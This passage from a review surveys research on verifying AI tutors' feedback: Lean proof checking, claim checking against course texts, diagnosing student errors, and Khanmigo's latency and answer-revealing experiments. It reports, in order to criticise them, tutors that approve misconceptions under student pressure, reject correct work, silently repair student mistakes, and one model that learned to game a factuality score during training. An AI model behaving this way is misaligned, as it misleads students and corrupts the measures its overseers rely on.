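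Gohr and colleagues wanted the assistant to admit when it did not understand a question or could not judge a solution. The feedback prompt they published does not tell it to do this, and they did not measure whether it did. They also found that a "non-hedged" teaching persona gave more useful feedback, but such a persona may be less likely to admit doubt. On a hard cryptography question, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 approved a wrong solution, and o4-mini criticised it but proposed another wrong answer. When the researchers submitted a largely correct solution to nearly the same question, all three models rejected it, and none expressed any doubt.

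The researchers did not report an overall rate of erroneous feedback. As an indirect measure, they had other models infer a grade from the assistant's feedback on each of 65 solutions and compared these grades with human ones. For the best version, the correlation was at least 0.572 with every grading model, while two human graders' marks correlated at 0.491.

This does not show that the assistant was better than a human. The human figure comes from comparing two independent sets of marks, whereas the assistant was compared with an agreed set, which should contain fewer accidental differences. The best version was one of 40 combinations of model and workflow, and the researchers had used about half of the questions while developing the prompts. A message that implies the right grade can also contain a false sentence.

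On five deliberately difficult questions, GPT-4.1 gave poor feedback every time, and o4-mini and GPT-5 each did well on two. GPT-5 did well on four with a different workflow, in which it analysed the student's proof before writing feedback.

A mark scheme depends only on the question, so a teacher can correct it once and use it for every student. Gohr and colleagues suggest generating several versions in advance and asking a person to review any disagreements.

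### How LeanTutor checks a proof

Lean is a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its checker accepts a step only if the step follows by strict rules from what came before. Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *LeanTutor*, used it to build a prototype tutor for students who don't know the language:

1. **Translate and check.** GPT-4o mini translates the student's proof into Lean one step at a time, and Lean checks each addition. If Lean reports only that the proof is unfinished, the software continues. It treats any other error as the student's mistake and stops.
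2. **Find the next step.** The model proposes 12 possible next steps. The software tries those that Lean accepts, searching up to eight steps ahead for a complete proof.
3. **Write the feedback.** The model turns the error message and the next step into ordinary language. The student gets a description of the mistake, a hint and an explicit next step.

The researchers tested the translation on proofs about basic arithmetic, such as a + b = b + a. They wrote the "student" proofs themselves and made incorrect ones by deleting a step near the end. A translation counted as correct if it matched the reference version or had the same effect. For an incorrect proof, the translation had to be correct up to the mistake, and the mistake had to cause an error in Lean.

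| Translation method | Steps in correct proofs | Whole correct proofs | Incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 32.9% | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| Step by step, with a staff solution | 56.8% | 18.0% | 30.1% |
| All at once, with a staff solution | 51.8% | 26.7% | 21.9% |

The staff solution, which the model received in both English and Lean, helped a great deal, but the model relied on it too much. In 51% of failed translations, the model had copied a step from the staff solution. When the right step was not in the staff solution, the model translated it correctly only 32% of the time. The tutor is therefore likely to be least reliable for students who take a different approach from the staff solution.

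The researchers tested the feedback on 21 of the 44 incorrect proofs that had translated correctly. Two graduate students rated its accuracy out of 5, each taking half of the proofs:

| Feedback | GPT-4o mini alone | LeanTutor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the error | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Hint or question | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Next step | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Lean improved the advice on how to continue but did not make the description of the mistake more accurate. These ratings also exclude the 70% of incorrect proofs whose translation failed, and feedback on those proofs would probably be worse.

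### When the translation is wrong

Lean checks the translated proof, which may differ from the student's. If the model mistranslates a correct step, Lean may reject it, and the tutor will point out a mistake the student never made. If the model corrects a slip while translating, Lean may accept a step the student never wrote. When GPT-4o mini translated whole proofs at once with a staff solution, Lean accepted 50 of the 150 correct proofs as complete, but only 40 of those matched the reference step by step. Some of the other ten may have been acceptable variations.

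The same Berkeley group measured this problem with students. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that the group used in a linear algebra course. The system translates the steps of a student's proof into Lean and then back into ordinary mathematical language, so the student can see how the software interpreted each one.

Experts reviewed 137 proofs from 23 study sessions. The translation had changed the meaning of 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the wrong ones. In 12 of the 22 altered wrong steps, the model had silently fixed a small slip, such as a missing transpose (swapping a matrix's rows and columns), because Lean would not accept the statement otherwise. These fixes are particularly harmful in a tutor because they hide the mistakes it is supposed to find.

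Even when the translation was faithful, LeanSide failed to verify 4% of the correct steps, often because it could not find a formal proof of them. These failures add up over the several steps of a proof, and LeanSide reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs, a false alarm rate of 20%. It could also flag a wrong step correctly but misdescribe the mistake. Only 63% of the error messages for individual steps described the real mistake, because Lean often failed on details much finer than anything the student had written.

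Showing students the translation reduced the harm. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, and some found their own slips by noticing that the software's version differed. But they paid less attention to steps that the software had marked as verified, which is where a silent repair would appear.

LeanSide translated far more reliably than LeanTutor, but the two tests used different problems and different definitions of success. LeanSide also relied on a library of supporting results prepared for each question. Guo and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce the false alarms, but not to make the error messages much easier to understand. They suggest having a language model write clearer explanations, then checking those with formal verification before students see them.

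Even with better translation, a proof checker could not judge everything. Gohr and colleagues point out that a valid proof can be needlessly complicated or badly explained. In some geometry questions, the hardest part is turning a description in words into a mathematical problem, which has to be done before the checker can be used.

### Checking claims against course texts

In history or biology there is often nothing to calculate, but software can compare a tutor's statements with a textbook. Many tutors already use **retrieval**, which searches the course material for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model writes. Retrieval makes errors less likely but does not check the draft. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026) note in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* that a tutor can link to a real textbook passage and still misinterpret it. Their tutor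 displays a score for how well each passage matches the question, but this score does not measure how likely the answer is to be correct.

*EduGuard*, the programming tutor with a separate verifier, checks each draft against the course material. The software splits the draft into single claims. "Mitochondria produce most of a cell's ATP and have their own DNA", for example, would become two claims. It retrieves three passages from the course material for each claim, and the verifier estimates how likely each passage is to support it. A claim passes if at least one estimate reaches 65%. If more than 20% of the claims fail, the tutor writes a new draft. If the new draft fails too, the tutor offers guidance instead of a direct answer.

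The developers tested this on 600 programming questions written by instructors and teaching assistants, with Llama 3.1 8B as the tutor. The verifier reduced the share of the tutor's claims that the course material did not support from 10.0% to 4.9%. When the tutor model checked itself, the share was 7.7%. The share of correct replies rose by less with the verifier, from 86.8% to 90.1%, because a claim can be true even if the course material doesn't support it.

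The limit on unsupported claims determined how often the check interfered with acceptable replies:

| Unsupported claims allowed per reply | Unsupported claims overall | Acceptable replies needlessly refused or rewritten | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

At the 20% setting, a reply with five claims can reach the student even if one has no support.

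The developers also examined 110 of the system's errors. The most common cause, at 31%, was that the software had retrieved too little relevant material. Another 24% involved questions about what a piece of code does, which the verifier could not settle without running the code. A history tutor would not have the second problem, but it would still need to find the right passage. In science, *TeachMateGPT* (2026) reports a similar benefit from checking assessment questions against the curriculum. Removing the check lowered the system's score for faithfulness to its sources from 0.96 to 0.79. These questions go to teachers, who can review them before students see them.

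Checking against a narrow source can make true statements look unsupported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked claims in biographies against web search and Wikipedia, and Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Similarly, a tutor that checks its answers against a single textbook could flag a correct example of its own as unsupported.

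The measured share of unsupported claims also depends on the verifier. For the same kind of output, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reported about 3% with a lenient verifier and 14% to 18% with a strict one. Much of the difference came from strict verifiers rejecting claims that the sources did support. EduGuard's 4.9% can therefore be compared with another tutor's figure only if both used the same verifier and procedure.

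Small factual errors can pass an automatic check because the rest of the sentence agrees with the source. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an expert review of 100 claims that an automatic check had accepted. Five were wrong, all in details. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. A second judge model had rejected three of the five, so adding another verifier can help catch such errors. In a tutor, the equivalent might be a date that is off by a year or a definition that omits its main condition.

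A statement can also be true and well supported but useless to the student. If a student asks why leaves are green and the tutor replies that photosynthesis takes place in chloroplasts, a biology textbook will support the reply, but it doesn't answer the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that a standard method of scoring claims counted irrelevant and repeated statements as supported, which raised the score. One model had learned to exploit this during training.

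Relevance therefore needs its own check. *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding* (2026) describes a tutor for the Moodle learning platform and reports separate scores for faithfulness to the course material and relevance to the question. The mode for quick, direct answers scored highest on faithfulness (0.92), while the exam-coaching mode scored highest on relevance (0.82). A third mode scored low on relevance by design, because it replies with guiding questions instead of answers. An automatic relevance check could reject a good hint for not answering the question.

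## Checking the student's work before replying

Suppose a student is solving 10 − 2(x − 3) = 4, where the answer is x = 6, and writes:

1. 10 − 2x − 6 = 4
2. 4 − 2x = 4
3. x = 0

The first line is wrong, because −2 times −3 is +6. The other two lines follow correctly from it. A tutor that has the correct answer may still reply, "You've expanded the brackets well. Now look again at how you solved 4 − 2x = 4." Here the tutor has praised the incorrect step and asked the student to recheck a correct one. A calculator check would miss this mistake because the reply contains no false equation.

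A second student writes 2(x − 3) = 6, then x − 3 = 3, then x = 6. This is valid and shorter than expanding the brackets first. But if the tutor's worked solution starts that way, the tutor may tell the student that a step is missing.

An AI tutor has to check the student's lines as well as its own. In pure algebra, a program can do this by solving each line, and Khanmigo's Math Agent has tools for this. Word problems are harder, because the arithmetic in a step such as "so each room needs 12 tiles" can be correct even when the student has misread the question. A language model usually has to judge those steps.

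### Diagnosis first, reply second

Many tutors judge the student's work and write the reply in a single call. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, separate these steps. A verifier reads the problem and the student's solution and produces a diagnosis. A separate call then writes the reply, using the diagnosis, the conversation and the student's solution. This method, known as verify-then-generate tutoring, does the checking before a reply is drafted, whereas a review loop does it afterward.

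To train and test verifiers, Daheim and colleagues asked teachers to mark the first wrong step in a set of 1,002 solutions to GSM8K problems. Later errors often follow from the first, so the teachers ignored them. A second teacher marked a tenth of the solutions, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.75). GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong solutions, which came from MathDial, an earlier collection of tutoring conversations. MathDial's developers had sampled 50 solutions per problem and kept the most common wrong one. Daheim and colleagues added rephrased correct solutions for balance. Real students skip steps and use looser notation, so their work is probably harder to check.

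The verifiers differ in how much they tell the reply writer. For the first student above, they might produce:

| Verifier | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Correct-or-incorrect label | The solution is incorrect. |
| Step label | The first error is in step 1. |
| Error description | In step 1, the student multiplied −2 by −3 and got −6 instead of +6. |
| Step alignment | Steps 2 and 3 have no match in the reference solution, which has 16 − 2x = 4 and x = 6 instead. |

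Step alignment uses an algorithm that biologists developed to compare protein sequences. The software turns each step into a vector that represents its meaning, then finds the best overall pairing between the student's steps and those of a reference solution, keeping both in order. Unpaired steps count as missing or extra. In the invented output above, the lines 10 − 2x − 6 = 4 and 10 − 2x + 6 = 4 differ by one sign, so their vectors may be similar enough for the software to pair them and miss the real error. On 30 hand-aligned solutions, the best version of this method was 61.4% accurate.

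The first test was whether models could tell right solutions from wrong ones and find the first wrong step. The scores are F1 scores, with a maximum of 1:

| Model | Right or wrong, no reference | Right or wrong, with reference | First wrong step, no reference | First wrong step, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
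| Llama 3 70B | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on the teachers' marks | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

When given a reference solution, GPT-3.5 could almost always tell whether the student was right, which may require only comparing final answers. No model scored above 0.70 at finding the wrong step, which requires following the student's reasoning. Training made a small model good at judging whether the student was right, but not at finding the wrong step.

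Four teachers then rated replies in 40 conversations, without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-3.5 wrote all the replies except the human ones:

| Diagnosis given to GPT-3.5 | Reply names the root cause | Reply is factually correct | Reply offers a next step without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Error category, such as "careless" | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
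| Error description | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% |
| Step alignment | 57.5% | 60.0% | 27.5% |
| *Human teacher's reply* | 35.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% |

The error description worked best, raising correct replies from 15 to 25 out of 40. A category alone led to fewer correct replies than no diagnosis, perhaps because "careless" suggests the kind of mistake but not its location. The comparison left out the two simple labels, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing the location alone.

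The ratings are unreliable. The teachers often disagreed with each other, with kappas of 0.13 to 0.25, and judged fewer than half of the human replies correct. Because they rated blind, this noise should affect every method similarly, so the advantage of a description over no diagnosis is more believable than the exact percentages. Some of that advantage may come from letting GPT-3.5 work out the error before replying, as reasoning models already do.

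### Locating the error with the solution in view

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested six models on the harder task, naming the first wrong step in a solution. They used wrong solutions from Daheim and colleagues' dataset, which averaged about 6 steps, and 2,077 wrong solutions to competition problems from PRM800K, which averaged about 13. Each model was tested under three conditions: with no reference solution, with the dataset's reference solution, and with a corrected version of the student's own solution.

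The researchers' proposed remedy was to have the model write a corrected version of the student's work. The model received the reference solution and rewrote the work, keeping the student's method and changing only what was wrong. It then compared the original with the rewrite. For the first student above, the rewrite would begin 10 − 2x + 6 = 4, which makes the changed sign easy to see.

The table gives the percentage of first errors that each model located:

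| Model | School problems: no reference | Reference | Corrected version | Competition problems: no reference | Reference | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
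| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Random guess | 18.3 | – | – | 9.5 | – | – |

Even when given the solution, the models missed at least a third of the errors on school problems and half on competition problems. Llama 3 70B scored much lower here than in Daheim and colleagues' test, probably because that test included correct solutions, for which the model only had to report no error.

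The remedy added almost 12 percentage points for Llama 3 70B on school problems but only one for GPT-4o, and it slightly hurt LearnLM, a Google model trained for tutoring. It helped more on competition problems, where GPT-4o gained nearly six points. Qwen2.5-Math got worse on both sets. When it rewrote a solution, it often left the student's first error in place and made false deductions later to reach the reference answer, even though it could solve the same step correctly when working alone.

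Across the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to locate a student's error in it. However, most of the models solved nearly all the school problems, so a relationship would be hard to detect there. How closely the reference matched the student's steps up to the error mattered more. The kind of error also mattered. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to point to a step well after the misunderstanding. A tutor that did this would correct the student's arithmetic instead of the misunderstanding.

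*From Solver to Tutor* compared how well models find an error with how well they produce a correct solution, using right and wrong solutions to problems from kindergarten to grade 8. GPT-4o scored 78.3 out of 100 for finding the first error and then wrote a correct solution 90.9% of the time. For LearnLM 1.5 Pro, the figures were 74.6 and 94.4%. The two scales differ, but the results suggest that a model can often solve the problem from scratch without working out where the student went wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on both measures, with 87.5 and 96.7%, but it had also generated most of the test material, which may have helped.

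### Inventing errors in correct work

Newer models are much better at finding errors, at least in tidy work. The thirteen models that Apostolakis and colleagues tested on truss problems failed on only 84 of 2,795 flawed solutions. In 50 of those cases the model flagged an error but named the wrong step, and in 30 it marked the solution as correct.

When the student's solution was correct, the same models failed in 553 of 2,600 cases (21%), nearly always by telling the student that the work was wrong. The insistent student in this test also asked the model not to say that the work looked right, which pushed it further towards calling the work wrong. Several models did worse on problems the researchers had written than on textbook problems, by 19 percentage points in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models may be more willing to defend solutions they have seen before, in which case errors would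 be most likely on a teacher's own exercises, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

Pressure from students can also lead a tutor to approve an error. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) used simulated students who defended misconceptions by citing their notes, asking not to be told they were wrong, or using advanced terms that did not apply at their level. GPT-5.2 accepted the misconceptions more often under the first two kinds of pressure than under the third, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often accepted them when students used the advanced terms.

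Models can reject correct work even without pressure, especially if the method is unusual. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* found that the model sometimes compared a student's proof with the instructor's and gave a lower mark because the approach was different. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. On one of the later parts of a problem, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but each group agreed with the model only 33% of the time. In much of this disagreement, the model had found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistants did.

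*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes models that recognised a solution as valid but still deducted points for its layout. In other cases, the models misread the final answer and marked correct work wrong. Herklotz and colleagues found a different error in the Munich statistics exam. Some exercises supplied an intermediate value for students who had failed to calculate it themselves, but GPT-4 sometimes ignored this and treated use of the value as a mistake.

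A reference solution therefore helps a model find real errors, but it can also lead the model to mistake a valid alternative for an error. Step alignment is especially likely to make this mistake, since it would list the second student's shortcut as a missing step and an extra one. Rewriting the student's own solution should be safer, because a correct solution needs no changes. However, Srivatsa and colleagues tested only wrong solutions, so they could not show whether their remedy reduces false criticism.

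Small models tend to call more answers wrong as a conversation gets longer. Many tests of mistake identification can miss this because they include no right answers, and they can make the extra context look helpful. In the *MisconceptDialogue* experiments, Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the whole conversation instead of only the last message. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 86% on a set with only wrong answers, but fell from 51% to 32% on a set in which 75% of the answers were right.

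### When the diagnosis is wrong

In verify-then-generate tutoring, the model writing the reply may fluently explain a wrong diagnosis as if it were correct. Daheim and colleagues compared replies based on correct and incorrect descriptions of the student's error. With Llama 3 70B, 20 of the 28 replies based on a correct description were factually correct, compared with 4 of the 12 based on an incorrect one. The share of replies that named the root cause was 82% with a correct description and 42% with an incorrect one.

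At these rates, perfect descriptions would raise the share of correct replies from 60% to only 71%, so the reply writer also makes mistakes. The comparison may also overstate how much wrong descriptions harm replies. Llama 3's descriptions were right for 87.5% of three-step problems but only 50% of five-step problems, and longer problems may lead to worse replies regardless of whether the description is right. With GPT-3.5, 62.5% of replies were factually correct whether the description was right or wrong.

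Lee and colleagues tested the effect more directly by giving tutors a deliberately wrong diagnosis. The tutors were the same five small open models as before, and GPT-5-mini played the student. After the conversation, the student tried a new problem:

| Information given to the tutor | Student solved the new problem |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 76.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the same general type | 80.8% |
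| No diagnosis | 78.5% |

The differences were not statistically significant, but wrong diagnoses could still be harmful. The tutors may not have used the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have corrected its mistake after any reasonable explanation. Real students who hold a misconception may be harder to persuade. The result shows that even an accurate verifier can add nothing if the reply writer doesn't use its output.

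Detecting a wrong answer is also a different skill from identifying the misconception behind it. In the same study, Mistral-7B was the best of the five models at judging a mixture of right and wrong answers, but the worst at choosing the student's misconception from a list of 55, with at most 25.5% correct. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest score, 54.5%. A developer who chose a verifier by how well it detects mistakes could therefore pick one that is bad at identifying their causes.

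Petukhova and colleagues measured what a correct verdict is worth to the reply writer. They trained Qwen3-8B on tutoring conversations and varied the information in its prompt. GPT-5 then judged whether the replies were factually sound:

| Information in the prompt | All replies sound | Student was wrong | Student was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 46.3% | 21.5% | 69.1% |
| Plus the reference solution | 49.7% | 26.5% | 71.0% |
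| Plus a correct-or-incorrect flag | 55.6% | 35.9% | 73.7% |
| Plus both | 59.7% | 39.7% | 78.1% |

Here, a one-word verdict helped more than a full solution. After a second stage of training, though, the model did worse with the verdict alone (39.2%) than with only the conversation (48.4%). It still did best with both the verdict and the solution (60.1%). Petukhova and colleagues conclude that tutors may benefit from separate components for solving the problem, checking the student and writing feedback. Their verdicts came with the dataset, whereas a working tutor would depend on a verifier that is sometimes wrong, so they describe the results with reference solutions as upper bounds.

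A stronger model needs less help, and nearly all of GPT-5's own replies were sound whether the student was right or wrong. But when GPT-5 evaluated its sound replies, it rated 94.0% as identifying the mistake and 81.4% as locating it. A small model trained to evaluate tutors gave lower figures of 85.1% and 66.2%.

### Asking the student when unsure

Some uncertainty comes from the student's answer itself, and a better verifier can't remove it. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, give the example of a student who answers −4 to (−2)². The student may have squared 2 and then put the minus sign back, or multiplied −2 by the exponent. A different question can separate the two:

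| What the student does | (−2)² | (−3)² | (−2)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct rule | 4 | 9 | −8 |
| Leaves the minus sign outside the power | −4 | −9 | −8 |
| Multiplies by the exponent | −4 | −6 | −6 |

Asking for (−3)² gives three different answers, whereas (−2)³ would be a poor choice because a student with the first misconception would get it right.

If the evidence leaves a 45% chance of each of two misconceptions and a 10% chance of a careless slip, even the best possible diagnosis will be wrong 55% of the time. Xu and Yu prove that a model with only the question and the answer cannot lower this error rate by reasoning further. More evidence could lower it, such as the student's written working, earlier answers or reply to a new question.

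Xu and Yu's proposed system keeps a set of possible causes of a student's mistake instead of choosing one. It uses past answers with known causes to decide how large the set must be to contain the true cause in, say, 90% of cases on a topic. If one cause remains, the tutor treats it as a tentative diagnosis and checks it. If several remain, an algebra program looks for a small change to the problem that would distinguish them. If it finds none, or if no cause fits, the tutor asks for more information or refers the student to a teacher. The 90% rate would hold on average for the topic, not for each student, and only if new answers resemble the old ones. Xu and Yu report no test of the system with students.

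A question also has to be specific. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts a tutor as recognising a mistake if it asks a question aimed at the error, but not if it asks, "Can you go through your steps again?" When Petukhova and colleagues tested SocraticLM, an open tutoring model, about half of its replies were factually sound, partly because it often asked general questions that could hardly be false. GPT-5 rated only 4.6% of those replies as clearly identifying the student's mistake.

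For the student who wrote 10 − 2x − 6 = 4, a good question would be "What do you get when you multiply −2 by −3?" If the verifier's output leaves it unclear whether there is an error, it is safer to ask "How did you get from the first line to the second?", since this doesn't suggest that a valid method is wrong. That question is especially useful when the final answer is right but the verifier flags the reasoning, because at the rates Imran and Bulathwela measured, about four in five of those flags would be false alarms.

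The best evidence that questions can help comes from an experiment by Asher and colleagues using the fencing problems described at the start, which randomly assigned 400 adults to different kinds of feedback. Participants whom the tutor questioned after an error later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on similar problems than those who read explanations, although their session took nearly twice as long. Explanations tailored to the participant's own error showed no benefit over generic ones, so a tutor may lose little by asking a question before it decides what went wrong. But this tutor's questions guided participants towards a known equation, and the experiment did not test questions meant to find out whether a student had made a mistake, or which one.

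## Delay, revealed answers and human review in live lessons

In a live lesson, the student has to wait while the tutor runs its checks. Khanmigo's Math Agent examines each message before the tutor model can start its reply, and students and teachers told Khan Academy in interviews that the replies came too slowly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the organisation tested ways to make the agent faster without letting more mathematical errors through. In these live experiments, the software randomly assigned each conversation to either a changed version of Khanmigo or the existing one. Khan Academy summarised the results in a blog post, *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor*, and Udeshi and colleagues gave more detail in their paper.

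### Making the Math Agent faster

Four changes shortened the wait, and Khan Academy reports that mathematical accuracy held steady after each one:

| Change to the Math Agent | Time saved per reply | Conversations in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Faster model | 0.3 seconds | 1.35 million |
| Shorter output | 3 seconds | 352,000 |
| Checking only the steps the student had done | 0.4 seconds | not stated |
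| Skipping unneeded checks | about 0.3 seconds | 1.04 million |

Shortening the agent's output saved ten times as much time as using a faster model, because the tutor can't start until the agent has finished writing. Udeshi and colleagues report that after they instructed the agent to aim for under 50 words, the median time to a full reply fell by 32.7%. Together with the three seconds saved, this suggests that reply time fell from about nine seconds to about six, although the estimate mixes a mean with a median. Conversations also had 4.7% more turns (plus or minus 3.0).

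The third change stopped the agent from working out the rest of the solution. It saved less than half a second but halved how often Khanmigo gave away the answer.

The agent had been running on every message in every subject, which was wasteful, so the fourth change was to skip it in some conversations. Khan Academy tried two ways to decide when to skip it. One used a small language model to judge whether a conversation contained mathematics, and the other looked up the subject of the course. Both saved almost the same amount of time, so Khan Academy chose the lookup because it was simpler. As a result, the agent no longer checks calculations in science courses. A small rise in errors there could be hard to see in an average over all conversations.

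Whether accuracy stayed "steady" also depends on how Khan Academy counts errors. It uses the judge model that missed 41% of the errors found by human experts, so a change that mainly added errors of the kind the judge misses would look harmless. Neither account gives the error rates before and after each change.

However, the method can detect a large effect. Stirrup (2026) summarises a talk by Khan Academy's Kelli Hill about two changes that failed. Removing the Math Agent altogether made Khanmigo faster but doubled its mathematical errors, so the team reversed the change at once. Switching to GPT-5 also saved time but lowered accuracy, and the team reversed that too. Stirrup wrote the summary for GrowthBook, whose software Khan Academy uses to run its experiments.

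If errors doubled without the agent, the agent was preventing about half of the errors that Khanmigo would otherwise have made. This is the most direct evidence that a check reduces errors in live tutoring. But it comes from a supplier's summary of a talk, and the summary doesn't include error rates. A rise from 1% to 2% of conversations would matter much less than a rise from 10% to 20%.

### How a check can give away the answer

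Suppose a student solving 3x − 5 = 10 has reached 3x = 15 and asks what to do next. An agent that solves the whole problem might return "Correct so far. Divide both sides by 3 to get x = 5." The software adds this to the tutor model's prompt, and the model is likely to repeat it despite an instruction in the same prompt not to reveal the answer. An agent that comments only on the student's own steps would return "Correct so far", which doesn't reveal the answer.

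The wording of the agent's advice probably leads Khanmigo to give away answers, since Khanmigo's prompt for an exercise already includes the correct answer. Udeshi and colleagues believe that a section of guidance in the agent's output overly influenced the reply and diluted the main instructions. When they cut back this guidance and told the agent to focus on the student's steps, Khanmigo gave away the final answer 85.5% less often (±5.6), but cognitive engagement also fell by 18.1% (±7.5).

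The fall in engagement therefore came from the limit on guidance, not the shorter output, which the paper reports as a separate experiment with no significant change in cognitive engagement. The limit on guidance closely matches the third change in the blog post, so the two accounts probably describe the same change or two versions of it. Khan Academy's post does not mention the fall and reports that the quality measures for its work on the agent's speed held steady.

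The two accounts also give different figures for the drop in how often Khanmigo gave away answers, 50% in one and 85.5% in the other. The figures may come from different tests, but a correction for judge errors could also explain the gap. Udeshi and colleagues apply such a correction, and it's unclear from the blog post whether its figure is corrected too. The judge for this measure misses 29% of revealed answers and wrongly flags 3% of other cases. If Khanmigo originally revealed the answer in about 6% of cases, a true fall of 85.5% would appear as a fall of about 50% in the judge's raw counts.

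The drop in cognitive engagement may not mean students were thinking less. A judge model scores this measure from the students' messages and counts a request for the answer as passive. A student who once got the answer on the first request might now ask three times, which adds passive messages. Udeshi and colleagues favour this explanation after looking at conversations, and the number of turns did rise by 7.7%. A better test is whether students solved the next problem without help. The paper lists no significant change in that measure for this experiment, so there is no sign that withholding the answer helped or harmed learning in the short term.

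Other evidence does suggest that revealing answers can reduce learning. Asher and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students learned less mathematics when they practised with an unrestricted chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed this loss, but its users learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes.

Improvements of this kind also tend to fade. Udeshi and colleagues found that students who try to coax the answer out of Khanmigo soon discover new ways to do it after each change. The number of revealed answers also depends on the model that writes the replies. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 cut revealed answers by 96.7%, with no change to the agent.

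### Whether a slower tutor teaches less

Khan Academy assumes that faster replies keep students engaged. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset on this. In the study, 2,383 adults, most of them aged 18 to 24, prepared for the mathematics or verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. They took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. The AI tutors raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), about as much as the human tutors did.

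Among the AI tutors, the median reply took 1.9 seconds with GPT-5.4 mini and 31.0 seconds with GPT-5.5 Pro. Students sent fewer messages to slower tutors (rank correlation −0.81 across the 12 tutors used in both subjects), but reply time had almost no correlation with learning gain (−0.007). Students of GPT-5.5 Pro sent the fewest messages, 13.5 on average, yet gained 15.7 points, the second-highest gain. Students of GPT-5.4 mini sent 29.8 messages and gained 13.0 points, though the study found no significant differences in gain among the tutors.

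Northcutt and colleagues then compared individual sessions, adjusting for the tutor, the student's starting score and the version of the test. In mathematics they found a chain of three associations:

1. Replies that took ten seconds longer went with 5.2 fewer student messages.
2. Ten more messages went with 0.52 more practice problems solved correctly at the first attempt.
3. Ten more of these correct problems went with a gain that was 5.6 percentage points larger.

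These associations do not show that delay reduces learning, because nobody randomly varied the delay. Students received their AI tutors at random, but the tutors differ in much more than speed. Within one tutor, a session may be slow because it has harder questions and longer explanations. Slow replies also use up part of a fixed hour, so the number of messages can fall even if students stay interested. The last link could arise simply because students who learn quickly solve more practice problems and also improve more on the test.

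The analysis was also exploratory. Northcutt and colleagues chose which definition of each measure to display after comparing several. After they corrected for all 276 tests, the three mathematics results were still significant, but none of the corresponding verbal results were. When they tested whether messages in the first half hour predicted correct practice in the second, the link in mathematics was no longer significant. They also excluded sessions with very little student activity, which could hide the harm if long waits made some students give up.

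Even if every link were causal, multiplying the three figures gives a loss of only about 0.15 percentage points for ten extra seconds per reply. The three seconds that Khan Academy saved would avoid about a third of that loss. The calculation leaves out any effect of delay that doesn't pass through messages and practice, but it suggests that a few seconds of waiting would do little to reduce the benefit of a check that prevents errors that mislead students.

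In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each GPT-4o reply to begin during writing and advice tasks. The length of the wait did not affect how they used the model, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful. Many participants took a delay as a sign of deliberation, although some found the long waits frustrating. These were adults with a task to finish, so the results may not carry over to a 13-year-old in a mathematics lesson.

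In other studies, students and users have been less patient. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), several students in a programming course said that waiting for replies interrupted their learning, although they otherwise liked the tutor. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that longer delays made conversational characters seem less competent and less engaging. People may expect faster answers from a conversational character than from a text box.

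### Human review of every draft

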